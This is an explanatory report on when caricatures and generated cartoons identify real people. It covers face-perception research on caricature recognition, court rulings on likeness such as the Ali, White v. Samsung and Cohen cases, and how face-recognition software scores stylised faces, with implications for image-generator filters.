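The students gave their highest ratings to accurate drawings and 25 per cent caricatures, which scored about the same. The 50 per cent caricatures got lower ratings than the accurate drawings with one of the two norm faces and similar ratings with the other. For faces the students had managed to name, the 50 per cent caricature scored 5.1 out of 7, the accurate drawing 5.2 and the anticaricature 2.1.

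Rhodes and colleagues then gave a smaller set of drawings to 20 undergraduates who did not know the people. Half rated the drawings with photographs in view, and half rated them from memory after seeing the photographs for a minute. They rated the accurate drawings highest, at 4.12, compared with 3.75 for 25 per cent anticaricatures and 3.29 for 25 per cent caricatures. This matters for any company whose reviewers compare a generated picture with a reference photograph of a person they have never seen, because they may mark down an exaggeration that people who know the person would accept.

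In studies using photographs and three-dimensional models, the preferred picture has mostly moved back towards the accurate one, or past it to an anticaricature. *Personally familiar faces* (Bülthoff and Zhao, 2019) used laser scans of staff at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Germany. Colleagues in a lecture hall saw 11 versions of each person together, from a 50 per cent anticaricature to a 50 per cent caricature, and wrote down which was the real face. Thirty-eight people judged ten men, and their choices peaked at the 20 per cent anticaricature. For seven women, the peak was at the 30 per cent anticaricature.

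Bülthoff and Zhao suggest that this result came from changes to the skin, rather than from people remembering their colleagues as more average than they are. They had exaggerated the skin as well as the shape, which made the caricatures blotchy and the anticaricatures smooth. In a follow-up that changed only the shape, people mostly chose the accurate face. When the same team instead mixed the men's faces with strangers' faces, choices also centred on the real one. People therefore seem to know quite precisely what their colleagues look like.

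The wider literature is hard to summarise, partly because reviewers describe the same experiments differently. Bülthoff and Zhao list a 2008 study by Kaufmann and Schweinberger among those in which people preferred anticaricatures. Itz and colleagues, who include Kaufmann and Schweinberger, say that people in the study's photographic experiment preferred the accurate picture. They do agree that the early experiments that found a preference for caricatures used line drawings, and that later experiments with photographs found a preference for accurate faces or slight anticaricatures. Colour may be an exception, since Lee and Perrett found that people preferred photographs of famous faces with exaggerated colouring.

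Familiarity may also affect how much exaggeration people want. Anderson and Livingstone (2024), in *The effect of caricaturing on the esthetic appeal of familiar faces*, cite earlier work in which people who knew a face better chose a more exaggerated photograph as the best likeness. They tested whether familiarity also makes a mild caricature more attractive as a portrait. Thirty-six people compared pairs of photographs of 20 celebrities, at nine levels from a 45 per cent anticaricature to a 45 per cent caricature, and chose the more appealing portrayal. Appeal fell steadily as caricature increased, and familiarity with the celebrity made no difference. The photographs dated from between 1950 and 1980 and the viewers' median age was 25, so few viewers may have known the faces really well.

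A voter can dislike a picture of the prime minister and think it gets her chin wrong, but still know immediately that it is her. Ratings of likeness or appeal therefore can't show that a picture fails to identify someone.

### Learning a face from its caricature

In most of these experiments, viewers learned a face in person or from accurate photographs before they saw the caricature. People can also see the caricature first, as when someone sees cartoons of a foreign minister for years before seeing the minister on television.

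O'Toole and coauthors had people study accurate or caricatured faces, then showed them accurate or caricatured faces and asked whether they had seen each one before. Exaggeration during study mainly helped people recognise the faces they had studied, while exaggeration in the test mainly made them less likely to mistake new faces for studied ones.

According to *Enhancing socio-emotional communication and quality of life in young cochlear implant recipients*, a 2022 review, people recognised accurate pictures of newly learned faces better if they had learned the faces from caricatures rather than from accurate pictures. Caricature may help most in poor viewing conditions, in older adults and in people who are worse than average at recognising faces, according to the review. Movement seems to work differently, since exaggerating how strangers' faces moved did not help people remember who the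 strangers were in *Caricatured facial movements enhance perception of emotional facial expressions*.

If these learning results hold for cartoons, a generated caricature could teach people a private person's face. An unkind drawing of a schoolteacher might help viewers recognise the teacher in the street, even if none of them knew who it showed when they first saw it. This is a guess, because the experiments used controlled exaggerations of strangers' faces over short periods.

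### From laboratory pictures to bold cartoons

In the experiments with known faces, people usually recognised a moderate caricature about as well as an accurate picture of the same kind. They sometimes recognised the caricature better, mainly when the pictures were sparse drawings, shown briefly or blurred. They did worse with anticaricatures in nearly every test. No experiment described here establishes that people recognise a caricature better than a good photograph, and the two early comparisons gave evidence against that claim.

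These findings are limited to moderate exaggeration. The program's line drawings in the 1987 ratings stopped at 75 per cent, and the photographs that Itz and colleagues used stopped at 45. McKone and colleagues chose 60 per cent because it gave the greatest benefit without visible flaws in the image or making the face look weird. Editorial cartoonists routinely want a face to look weird. A cartoonist who doubles the difference between the prime minister's chin and the average chin has exaggerated that feature by 100 per cent, and many cartoons go well beyond that.

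Uniform exaggeration will probably fail sooner than an artist's, because Brennan's program scrambles the features at levels of exaggeration where a cartoonist would enlarge the chin and leave the lips in order. Frowd and colleagues note that viewers can recognise an artist's extreme caricature from a few brush strokes, but that results with artists' caricatures are less consistent than with computer-made ones. The laboratory average is therefore a poor guide to any single cartoon, which may be an excellent likeness or a failure.

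Cartoons also include most of the detail that the experimental drawings leave out. In their experiment with newly learned faces, Rhodes and colleagues coloured in the hair, eyebrows and irises because people normally recognise such drawings more easily than plain lines. A generator draws the prime minister's silver bob and red glasses without being asked. Naming scores for plain line drawings therefore probably underestimate how often people would correctly name a famous person with a well-known look from a generated cartoon, even one exaggerated far more than any drawing in the laboratory. The scores may be a better guide for someone with ordinary hair and no glasses.

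The experiments show that if a company lets users make cartoons, they can exaggerate the shape of a famous face by almost half and viewers will still recognise it. To find out whether a much bolder drawing of the prime minister is still recognisable, the company would need to show that drawing to people who know her face and have not been told her name.

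## Recognisable to whom? Viewers, context and the legal test of identification

A test on people who know the prime minister's face can't show whether a tourist would recognise a cartoon of her, or how recognisable a cartoon of a schoolteacher would be.

A picture identifies a person to an audience if enough of that audience can tell whom it shows when they see it where it appears. Suppose someone posts an uncaptioned cartoon of a schoolteacher in a hypothetical town of 20,000 adults, 400 of whom know the teacher.

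| Audience | Size | Number who recognise the teacher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the town | 20,000 | 300 | 1.5% |
| Adults who know the teacher | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Colleagues at the school | 40 | 38 | 95% |

Under a rule about what the public recognises, the cartoon shows nobody. Under a rule about what acquaintances recognise, it plainly shows the teacher.

### Strangers and acquaintances looking at the same photographs

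The gap between the two groups is large even with ordinary photographs. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, downloaded 20 photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities and printed them on cards in black and white. They asked 20 British students who knew neither woman to sort the 40 shuffled cards into one pile for each person. The students had unlimited time but weren't told how many people there were. The median was 7.5 piles, the number ranged from 3 to 16, and no student got the answer right. Then 20 Dutch volunteers who knew both women sorted the same cards, and almost all made two correct piles.

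Nearly all the British students' mistakes came from splitting one woman into several people. On average, they made less than one mistake each of grouping the two women together. Andrews and Burton (2013) repeated the experiment in *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations* and again got 7.5 piles from people who didn't know how many faces to expect. According to *Expressive Faces Confuse Identity*, experiments of this kind have all reproduced the main result, but most have used only two faces, so some caution is needed.

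Acquaintances are also better at recognising people in bad pictures. *More than a sum of parts* describes an experiment in which people matched face photographs to poor security-camera images. Viewers who personally knew the people shown were right about 90 per cent of the time, and those who did not were significantly less accurate with the same images. None of these experiments used cartoons, but a stranger who cannot tell that two photographs show the same woman will probably have at least as much trouble matching a photograph to a caricature.

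Criminal courts take this difference into account. New York Courts' *Identification Non Eyewitness*, a guide to the rules of evidence, describes a case in which a detective identified the defendant as the gunman in a video. The state's highest court found that the detective did not know the defendant well enough for the identification to help the jurors, who could compare the video with the defendant in court.

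Familiarity is a matter of degree, and it depends on when and where someone knew the face. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a co-worker may recognise your adult face but not your childhood one, while an old school friend may do the reverse. Millions of people know a prime minister's face, but perhaps only a few hundred know a private person's. A picture that is unmistakable to those few hundred can look like nobody in particular to everyone else, including the staff of the company whose program made it.

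Using acquaintances as judges would cause a different problem, because familiarity makes people lenient. In a third experiment, Jenkins and colleagues had 20 students rate 12 photographs of each of 40 British celebrities for likeness, skipping any celebrity they did not know. The more widely known a celebrity was, the higher the likeness ratings from students who knew the face (correlation 0.95). The celebrity's name stayed on screen throughout, so the ratings measure what viewers will accept as a picture of someone, not whom they would have named unprompted. Jenkins and colleagues saw a problem for passports, since Britain requires someone who has known the applicant for two years to certify the photograph, and such a person will accept almost any photograph.

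A company also cannot replace human judges by measuring how far a new picture departs from the average of someone's photographs. Balas, Sandford and Ritchie (2023), in *Not the norm*, found that a good likeness of a person is not the same as an image close to that person's average.

### What courts have accepted as identification

Civil courts have to decide whether a picture identifies someone when a person sues over it, usually because it is an advertisement. A New York statute of 1903 forbids using a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Courts in California and elsewhere also recognise a right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. The maker may still have a defence after the plaintiff proves identification, but judges have taken a broad view of what can identify someone.

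In February 1978, *Playgirl* magazine printed a drawing of a nude black man sitting in the corner of a boxing ring with his hands taped. The caption was "Mystery Man", and a verse beside it called the man "the Greatest". In *Ali v. Playgirl, Inc*, Judge Gagliardi (1978) described the drawing as between art and cartoon. He recognised Muhammad Ali's cheekbones, nose, eyes, smile and hair, and he counted the ring and the nickname as further evidence that the man was Ali. He ordered the magazine to stop distributing the drawing while the case continued. Both sides had agreed that he could decide from the picture and its words alone, which was reasonable because he, like millions of others, knew Ali's face.

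An exaggerated drawing can identify someone just as firmly. The Tenth Circuit (1996), a federal appeals court, considered a set of baseball cards that mocked real players, including "Treasury Bonds" for Barry Bonds of the San Francisco Giants. The judges thought that nobody "the least bit familiar" with baseball could take him for anyone else. They were describing people who follow the game at least a little, and the cards gave those people punning names and well-known habits as well as faces.

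In other cases the person's face could not be recognised. Lothar Motschenbacher was a racing driver whose cars were always solid red, with a thin white pinstripe and a white oval behind the number, where other drivers had a circle. In 1970 a television commercial for Winston cigarettes used a photograph of a race with his car in the foreground. Its makers changed his number from 11 to 71 and added a spoiler with the brand's name on it, but left the stripe, the oval and the colour. Judge Koelsch (1974), in *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*, agreed with the trial court that nobody could recognise the driver. He sent the case back anyway, because the markings were unique to Motschenbacher's cars and several people who saw the commercial had recognised the car immediately. He distinguished an earlier suit over a photograph of an overturned racing car, which showed the car's underside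 with no driver and no markings.

Viewers had even fewer clues in Don Newcombe's case. In 1994 an advertisement for Killian's Red beer included a drawing of an old-fashioned baseball game with a pitcher winding up to throw. Readers could not identify him from his face, and the advertisement did not name him. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Remember That Time Don Newcombe Took On Coors* (2019), the brewer, Coors, admitted that the drawing came from a photograph of the 1949 World Series. The pitcher in the photograph was Newcombe. FanGraphs' *Don Newcombe and His Likeness* quotes the appeal judges' view that the drawn and photographed pitchers were "virtually identical", although the uniform number had changed from 36 to 39. Coors argued that the figure was a generic pitcher. The judges left a jury to decide whether the stance identified Newcombe, and they accepted that a stance could count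 as a "likeness" under California's statute, as *Intellectual Property Law*, a note in the Golden Gate University Law Review, explains. The parties settled in October 1998, so no jury decided the question.

Coors's admission is strong evidence of where the drawing came from, but much weaker evidence that readers in 1994 knew the windup of a man who had been retired for over thirty years.

In the best-known of these cases, an advertisement for Samsung video recorders showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, turning a letter on what looked like the set of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption was "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, who turned the letters on the real programme, sued. Writing for the appeal court in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, Judge Goodwin (1992) ruled that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under the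 statute, and declined to say when a caricature would become one. But the majority let her take a broader claim, over the use of her identity, to a jury.

Goodwin considered the details together. Plenty of women wear a long gown and large jewellery, and some of them may turn over letters while playing Scrabble, but only one does so on that set. For comparison, he imagined a bald robot in a red basketball uniform with the number 23, dunking one-handed with its tongue out, and argued that any sports fan would know it was about Michael Jordan. Samsung's staff and agency had also called their advertisement the "Vanna White" ad.

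Judge Alarcon dissented in part, arguing that the gown, hair and pose were common among game-show hostesses and that the set belonged to a role White happened to fill. When the full court refused to hear the case again, Judge Kozinski (1993), in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, argued that nobody would think of White without the game board, while anyone standing beside it would evoke her, even "a monkey in a wig and gown". He concluded that the majority had given her a right over what she did for a living.

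Neither dissenter doubted that viewers would think of White, and Alarcon said outright that they would. The judges disagreed about whether making people think of someone amounts to using her identity. The same question makes the robot a marginal case of likeness, since viewers could tell whom the joke was about but could also see that the picture showed a machine.

New York's highest court rejected a claim over figures that were plainly human. The video game *Grand Theft Auto V* has a character named Lacey Jonas, an "actress slash singer" who hides from photographers. Its artwork also shows a blonde woman being frisked by a police officer in one picture and taking a selfie in a red bikini in another. The actress Lindsay Lohan argued that they all evoked her. In *Lohan v Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc*, Judge Fahey (2018) held that a computer-generated figure can be a "portrait", but that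 these figures were generic young women with none of Lohan's particular physical features. The court rejected a similar claim by Karen Gravano over another character in the game on the same day (New York Court of Appeals, 2018).

Fahey also set out the procedure, in which a judge first considers the "quality and quantity" of the identifying features and asks whether anyone could identify the person from the advertisement alone. A jury decides whether the picture is a recognisable likeness only if the answer is yes. Lohan's claim failed at the first stage, so the court ruled on the pictures without evidence about how many players had thought of her.

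### One photograph, two people

Different audiences can recognise different people in the same photograph. In 1983 Christian Dior ran an advertisement showing an imaginary wedding party. Some of the guests were real celebrities, and one was Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked very much like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, the former First Lady. Dior had hired her through an agency for celebrity doubles. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984) a New York judge held that a close look-alike can be someone's "portrait or picture" even if that person was never in front of the camera, and he barred the advertisement.

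Reynolds's friends would have seen Reynolds in the photograph, while nearly everyone else saw Onassis. Both were partly right, since Reynolds had posed for it and Dior had chosen her because she looked like Onassis. Only Reynolds had agreed to the picture. If a user asks an image generator for a woman who looks just like a famous person, the program can produce the face without anyone posing, so the famous person is the only real person anybody can recognise in the result.

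### People whom only their acquaintances would know

On the Independence Day weekend of 1977, Susan Cohen, who was not famous, and her four-year-old daughter bathed nude in a stream on friends' land in Woodstock, New York. A photographer took a picture of them from behind, with neither face showing, and a company used it in magazine advertisements for a cellulite treatment. According to the New York Appellate Division (1984), Cohen's husband, Ira, recognised them while flipping through a magazine.

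Two trial judges examined the photograph and were certain that it contained no recognisable likeness. One opinion in the intermediate appeal, also titled *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc*, agreed and dismissed the husband's statement as self-serving. But the state's highest court held in *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* that the picture showed enough of the mother and child for the case to continue.

The trial judges were in much the same position as the British students with the Dutch photographs. Unlike her husband, who had years of experience, they did not know how Susan Cohen looked from behind. His evidence was weak in other ways. He was a party to the suit, and he said the photographer had earlier admitted taking pictures that day, so he may have half expected to find one.

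A German statute of 1907 generally requires a person's consent before anyone publishes their picture. German courts treat a picture as showing someone if a circle of acquaintances could recognise them, whether or not the face is visible. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to an advertisement that showed a goalkeeper from behind, and found that his build, posture and haircut were enough to identify him.

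The Federal Constitutional Court explained in 2007 why recognition by acquaintances can be enough, in a case about Maxim Biller's novel *Esra*, in which two characters resembled the author's former girlfriend and her mother. If only recognition by the wider public counted, the court reasoned, the law would protect only celebrities, although recognition by close acquaintances can do a person particular harm. The court also set a limit, because otherwise anyone with a passing resemblance to a character could complain. The identification must be obvious to a reader who knows the circumstances, which usually takes a great many matching details.

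### Four awkward pictures

A drawing of an unremarkable woman captioned "The prime minister takes a nap" is not a likeness of the prime minister, because without the caption it shows nobody in particular. The post as a whole still identifies her, just as a false claim attached a real aide's name to the pictures of the US president kissing a stranger. In New York, the words in an advertisement count towards identification, as "the Greatest" did for Ali, and the statute separately protects a person's name. An image generator's maker can check words that the program draws inside the picture, but not a caption that a user later types on another website.

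Some unnamed caricatures are recognisable only to the subject's colleagues. Students in the department could name some of the 1987 Stanford drawings, for example, but the general public could presumably name none. A German court would ask whether people in the department recognise the subject. A New York judge would start by looking for identifying features, which are hard for someone outside the department to find. The best evidence would come from people who know the subject, have no stake in the outcome and have not been told who the drawing is meant to be, because hearing a name can affect recognition. Motschenbacher's witnesses came fairly close to this standard because they had recognised the car while watching television, although he put them forward himself.

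The third picture is a cartoon cat with the prime minister's silver bob and round red glasses. Numbers can illustrate Goodwin's method of adding up details. If one woman in 50 has a silver bob, one in 200 wears round red glasses, and the two are unrelated, then one woman in 10,000 has both, or 2,000 in a country with 20 million women. If the cat is also standing at the prime minister's official lectern, only the prime minister fits.

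Most viewers won't need the lectern, though. As with the teapot, they will think of the only one of the 2,000 women they all know. Her fame largely makes up for the lack of uniquely identifying features. If one of the other 1,999 complained that the cat was her, hardly anyone would believe it.

In court cases, people have been identified by their hair, clothes, build and posture, and also by a car's paintwork, a game-show set and a nickname. In most of these cases, a single detail would have fitted many people, but the combination pointed to one. This kind of identification mostly favours celebrities, because the public has to know the details already, and only acquaintances know a private person's.

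In the last example, a user asks for an invented shopkeeper and gets a face that closely resembles a woman in Leeds. Neither the user nor the company has heard of her, but her friends may recognise her, and the picture is then identifiable to them on the definition used here. Kozinski used a similar case against the *White* ruling, imagining an advertiser in Florida that has to pay because its commercial reminds people in Reno, Nevada, of their local television anchor. Koelsch had noted that Californian law was divided, since earlier court decisions did not accept a mistake as a defence, while a new statute covered only someone who "knowingly" used another person's likeness.

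Chance doubles matter more for image generators than for advertisers because generators produce far more pictures. If one in a million of the 4 billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's tools showed a face that a real person's friends would mistake for that person, there would be 4,000 such images a week. Nobody knows the true rate. Reports from strangers would probably exaggerate it because, as *Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance* notes, people often take images of two different people for the same person. In the sorting experiments, viewers who knew the faces rarely mixed them up, although they had only two women to tell apart. Many apparent doubles would therefore probably fail a test with the supposed subject's friends. An image of a clothing model that a generator reproduces from its training data would pass because it shows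 that person's real face.

### Which audience should count

On appeal in *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc*, Judge Silverman argued that the right audience depends on what the law is protecting. Defamation injures a person's reputation, so it matters whether other people can tell who is meant, while New York's privacy statute protects a person's feelings, so it matters whether that person can tell. Taken strictly, this means a picture could violate Susan Cohen's rights even if she were the only one who recognised herself in it.

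False endorsement depends on a third audience, the people who see the advertisement. Goodwin pointed out that if viewers of Samsung's advertisement had not known who Vanna White was, they could not have thought she was recommending its video recorders. Recognition by her family would be irrelevant to that claim, as would White's own certainty that the robot was her. The German courts were concerned with the embarrassment of being recognised by people one meets every day.

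Different people witness each of these injuries, so no one audience is the natural one for deciding whether a picture identifies somebody. All of these audiences will usually recognise a cartoon of the prime minister, which makes it easy to overlook the choice of audience. A cartoon of the schoolteacher might satisfy Silverman's test and the German one but fail any test that relies on recognition by the public.

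If a company's reviewers look for people they recognise, they are in effect judging as the general public would, because they do not belong to the smaller groups who know a private individual. They will notice a cartoon of the prime minister but miss one of a teacher, whose colleagues would recognise it but will see it only after somebody has posted it.

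## Can software tell whose face a stylised picture shows?

Nobody on a company's staff would recognise a cartoon of the schoolteacher, but software could compare it with a photograph of the teacher if the company had one. Face recognition software already compares photographs with each other. Its scores drop with cartoons and caricatures, and a company that lowers the score it requires for a match to allow for this will start matching pictures to strangers.

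### How software compares two faces

The software first finds the face in each picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network converts the aligned face into a face embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. ArcFace, the network that Alper and colleagues used to compare generated faces with photographs, produces 512 numbers, and nobody decides what each one stands for. Developers train such networks on photographs of many people, adjusting them until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people don't.

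Most researchers compare two lists by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow from the same point and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the program has scaled every arrow to length 1, it can just multiply the lists number by number and add up the results. With three numbers instead of 512, a photograph at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a cartoon at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) score 0.48 + 0.384 + 0 = 0.864. A stranger at (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.36 against the same photograph.

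Finally, someone has to choose a match threshold, the lowest score that counts as the same person. At 0.5, the program would match the cartoon to the photograph and reject the stranger.

Genuine scores are much lower than 0.864. Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026), in *MYSTIQUE*, a system for replacing one actor's face with another's, measured them for 240 people. A real photograph of a person scored 0.677 on average against 24 other photographs of the same person, which is an angle of about 47 degrees. A sensible threshold therefore has to lie well below 0.677. Yu, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *GenEAva*, set theirs at 0.68 when they checked whether a generator had copied faces from its training pictures. None of its faces reached that score, but the average genuine photograph in the *MYSTIQUE* test would have narrowly missed it too. (Scores from different versions of ArcFace are not exactly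 comparable.)

When a user supplies a photograph, pictures from current image generators score fairly close to a real photograph. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, tested several generators for Phota Labs, a company that sells a tool for keeping faces consistent. New pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.64, and those from a rival, NB2, averaged 0.50. When GPT-Image-2 edited one picture repeatedly, the score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four edits. Ren and her coauthors compared each picture with the average of a person's photographs, which gives somewhat higher scores than Cheng and colleagues' method of averaging separate comparisons. They also calculated the share of pictures that would count as a match at each possible threshold. The generators hardly differed at loose thresholds but differed more at strict ones,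 so how often a generator keeps a face depends on the threshold chosen.

### What happens to the score when a face becomes a cartoon

Lu and Zhou (2025) compared programs that turn photographs into cartoons and anime in *Advancing Facial Stylization Through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision*. They reported an identity distance between each photograph and its stylised version, where a higher number means the faces are less alike by the software's measure. They also asked 50 volunteers to rate how faithful the results were to the photographs, from 0 to 5.

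| Program | Distance, cartoon | Volunteers' rating, cartoon | Distance, anime | Volunteers' rating, anime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleID | 0.18 | 4.3 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Lu and Zhou's program | 0.73 | 4.0 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| DualStyleGAN | 0.79 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 3.8 |
| Toonify | 0.85 | 3.7 | 0.91 | 3.2 |

StyleID mostly changes colours and fine texture, so its low distances are expected. The other three redraw the face. If the distance is one minus the cosine similarity, as is usual, Lu and Zhou's cartoons have a similarity of about 0.27 to their source photographs. DualStyleGAN's anime faces have a similarity of about 0.04, which is what one would expect from two unrelated people. Yet the volunteers rated the DualStyleGAN anime pictures almost as faithful as StyleID's, which the software scored far higher.

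The ratings are a loose check, because volunteers judging fidelity may have considered hair, pose and expression as well as identity, and they saw only five pictures per style. But Lu and Zhou had trained their own program with a penalty for losing the person's identity, as measured by face recognition software, and its cartoons still ended up far from the photographs.

Yu and colleagues asked people about identity directly. They generated realistic faces of people who do not exist, converted them into cartoon avatars in a 3D-animation style, and showed crowd workers 945 pairs side by side. The workers judged that 93 per cent of the avatars kept the identity of the realistic face. However, they had been told that the avatar was a version of that face and had no other faces to choose from, so they were confirming a match, like the Stanford students who saw the resemblance once they had heard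 the name. They might have matched far fewer avatars correctly if asked to choose the right face from several.

Caricature changes a face's proportions as well as its surface. *CaricHarmony* (Wang, Chen and Song, 2026) presents a system that combines a photograph of a person with a rough sketch of the exaggerated shape. Sixteen volunteers rated results from this and rival systems for likeness on a scale of 1 to 10, and software scored a larger set.

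| System | Volunteers' likeness rating | Software identity score |
|---|---|---|
| CaricHarmony | 6.83 | 0.751 |
| AutoToon | 6.73 | 0.763 |
| DemoCaricature | 6.03 | 0.759 |

The volunteers' preference for CaricHarmony over AutoToon is too small to mean much. Their lower opinion of DemoCaricature is more informative, because DemoCaricature and AutoToon had almost the same score from CLIP, a network that compares pictures and text in general and was not built for faces. When Wang and colleagues switched off the part of their system that enforces the sketch, the CLIP score rose to 0.775, and the results looked more like ordinary portraits. A developer who tuned a caricature program to raise this score would end up with less caricature.

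Machines made all of these pictures. The WebCaricature dataset contains 6,042 caricatures drawn by people and 5,974 photographs, according to Yu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used it for their software scores, but they took only the outlines of the caricatures, as sketches for their system to follow. Their results therefore show how well a generator can follow an artist's exaggeration, but not how often software would match the artist's own drawing to a photograph.

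### Exaggeration can help a network too

Exaggerating a face does not necessarily make it harder for software to recognise. Elson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which caricaturing improved the accuracy of deep neural networks, as it sometimes does for people.

A small calculation suggests how this could happen. Suppose that a face's difference from the average is an arrow of length 1, and that poor lighting pushes the arrow sideways by 1. The push turns the arrow by 45 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.71. A 50 per cent caricature lengthens the arrow to 1.5, so the same push turns it less and the cosine rises to 0.83. A 50 per cent anticaricature shortens the arrow to 0.5, and the cosine falls to 0.45. Real embeddings don't follow the geometry of a face this neatly, so the example only shows that a measure based on direction can favour exaggeration.

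Whether software recognises a caricature may depend on which parts of the face change. Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, altered the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, in pictures of faces. This changed the representations in two face recognition networks more than replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's did. A cartoonist who moves the prime minister's eyes closer together may therefore considerably lower the drawing's score as a match for her.

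The outline of the face seems to count for much less. In the *MYSTIQUE* test, a face-replacement program called InSwapper scored 0.715, higher than a real photograph of the person. But it had kept most of the jawline of the actor whose face it was replacing, and in 98 per cent of direct comparisons raters thought the *MYSTIQUE* result looked more like the right person. Cheng and colleagues were testing their own system, and their raters agreed with each other only moderately, but 98 per cent is hard to explain as noise. Cheng and colleagues also point out that such scores favour programs trained against the same recognition software. A cartoonist would exaggerate the prime minister's long chin, so a program that gives little weight to the jaw would miss much of what makes the drawing recognisable as her.

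Cheng and colleagues report that hairstyle and hair colour affect the scores, so a stranger with a silver bob might score higher than she would on her face alone. The teapot with the bob and red glasses would probably get no score, because the software has to find a face first.

Software also agrees with people more about some faces than others. Alper and colleagues had crowd workers rate how closely generated pictures of 100 celebrities resembled photographs of the same people, then compared the ratings with ArcFace scores. The correlation was 0.74 for white celebrities and 0.72 for Hispanic ones, but 0.44 for black and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. It was 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. If a company's filter has similar differences, a threshold that works acceptably for one group could be nearly arbitrary for another.

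### Training software on human judgements

One remedy is to train the software on people's judgements of which faces look alike. Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues (2025) did this in *PerFace* for face anonymisation, which aims to replace someone's face with one that looks different enough. They showed 18 participants sets of three faces and asked which of two looked more like the third, collecting three answers for each of 6,400 sets.

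On sets where all three answers agreed, ArcFace picked the same face as the participants 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After Kumagai and colleagues retrained it on the participants' choices, it matched those choices 91.7 per cent of the time. For faces not used in the retraining, the match rate rose from 69 to 86 per cent, and the latter figure is a fairer estimate of what a company could expect with new people.

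The pictures were all realistic, and the three faces in each set shared the same hair and skin tone. Someone could repeat the exercise with caricatures, but these results don't show how well it would work. The participants compared different people, so the retrained network learned to give high scores to lookalikes. An anonymiser needs this, but a company checking whether a cartoon shows the prime minister would want a low score for a woman who merely resembles her.

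### What a loose threshold costs

Yu and colleagues compared each of their realistic generated faces with photographs of 10,177 celebrities. The closest celebrity had an average similarity score of 0.47. Volunteers looked at 50 of these closest pairs, and each thought that between one and five showed the same person, so most were chance resemblances, at least to human eyes. A threshold low enough to match a cartoon that scores 0.27 against its own subject would probably also match most of these invented faces to some celebrity.

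How much this matters depends on how rarely the pictures show protected people. In an example with invented rates, a company checks a million cartoon faces against photographs of 1,000 people who have asked for protection. If one picture in 1,000 shows one of them, the company has to find 1,000 pictures among 999,000 others.

| Threshold | Protected people's pictures flagged | Other pictures flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
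|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5%, or 50 | 0.001%, or 10 | 83% |
| 0.40 | 40%, or 400 | 0.1%, or 999 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 80%, or 800 | 2%, or 19,980 | 4% |

At a threshold of 0.25 the company finds most of the caricatures, but it has about 25 wrong flags for every right one. This is because the false alarm rate, though only 2 per cent, applies to an enormous number of pictures of nobody in particular. If one in ten of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images contained a face, a 2 per cent rate would produce 8 million wrong flags a week. The same rate would be tolerable if protected people appeared in one picture in ten, because 82 per cent of the flags at that threshold would then be correct.

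Wrong matches become more likely as the list grows. In the example, a picture has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly matching someone on a list of 1,000 people, or about one chance in 50,000 for each person. With 10,000 people and the same threshold, the chance of at least one wrong match rises to about 18 per cent. A company that offered protection to every private person who asked would soon have a list that long.

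Staff could check the flagged pictures, which might work if they show a prime minister but would not help much if they show a teacher no reviewer has met.

The company can do better by using the name or photograph the user supplied. If a user has typed the prime minister's name, the program need only compare the result with her photographs, and the chance of a wrong match goes back to one in 50,000. If a user has uploaded a photograph, the program can compare it with the list before any picture is generated, so the lower scores for cartoons no longer matter. Neither method would find a face that appears when the user has given no name or photograph.

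### Telling a learned face from an invented one

Someone also has to collect the list of photographs, and people who worry about their likeness may not want to hand over more pictures of themselves. *NAMESAKES* offers a test that needs no photographs. Alper and colleagues reasoned that a generator that has learned someone's face will draw much the same face each time it gets the name, while the faces it draws for an unfamiliar name will vary.

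From the four pictures that each generator had made for every name, real or invented, they calculated two numbers. One is dispersion, the average squared distance of the four embeddings from their mean. Because every arrow has length 1, dispersion works out as

**dispersion = ¾ × (1 − average similarity between the pictures)**

The score is 0 if all four embeddings are identical and 0.75 if they have nothing in common. For invented names, the generator Stable Diffusion XL averaged 0.58, which corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.23.

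The other number is how close the average face for a name is to the nearest average face for any other name. Invented names that suggest the same sex and ethnicity tend to produce nearly the same generic face, so their averages are close together. A face that the generator has learned should appear only under its own name.

Alper and colleagues combined the two numbers to guess whether each name was real or invented. They were right 79 per cent of the time with Stable Diffusion XL and 72 to 75 per cent with the other three generators. For the more famous half of the names, accuracy rose to 90 per cent with Stable Diffusion XL and 78 to 83 per cent with the others. Accuracy fell for the less famous half, as expected, since the generators had learned few of those faces.

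The test is weaker for generators that produce little variety, since four similar faces may then reflect that lack of variety rather than anything the generator has learned about the person. It also can't separate people who share a name, such as Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the well-known machine learning researcher. Alper and colleagues advise against treating the result for a single name as conclusive.

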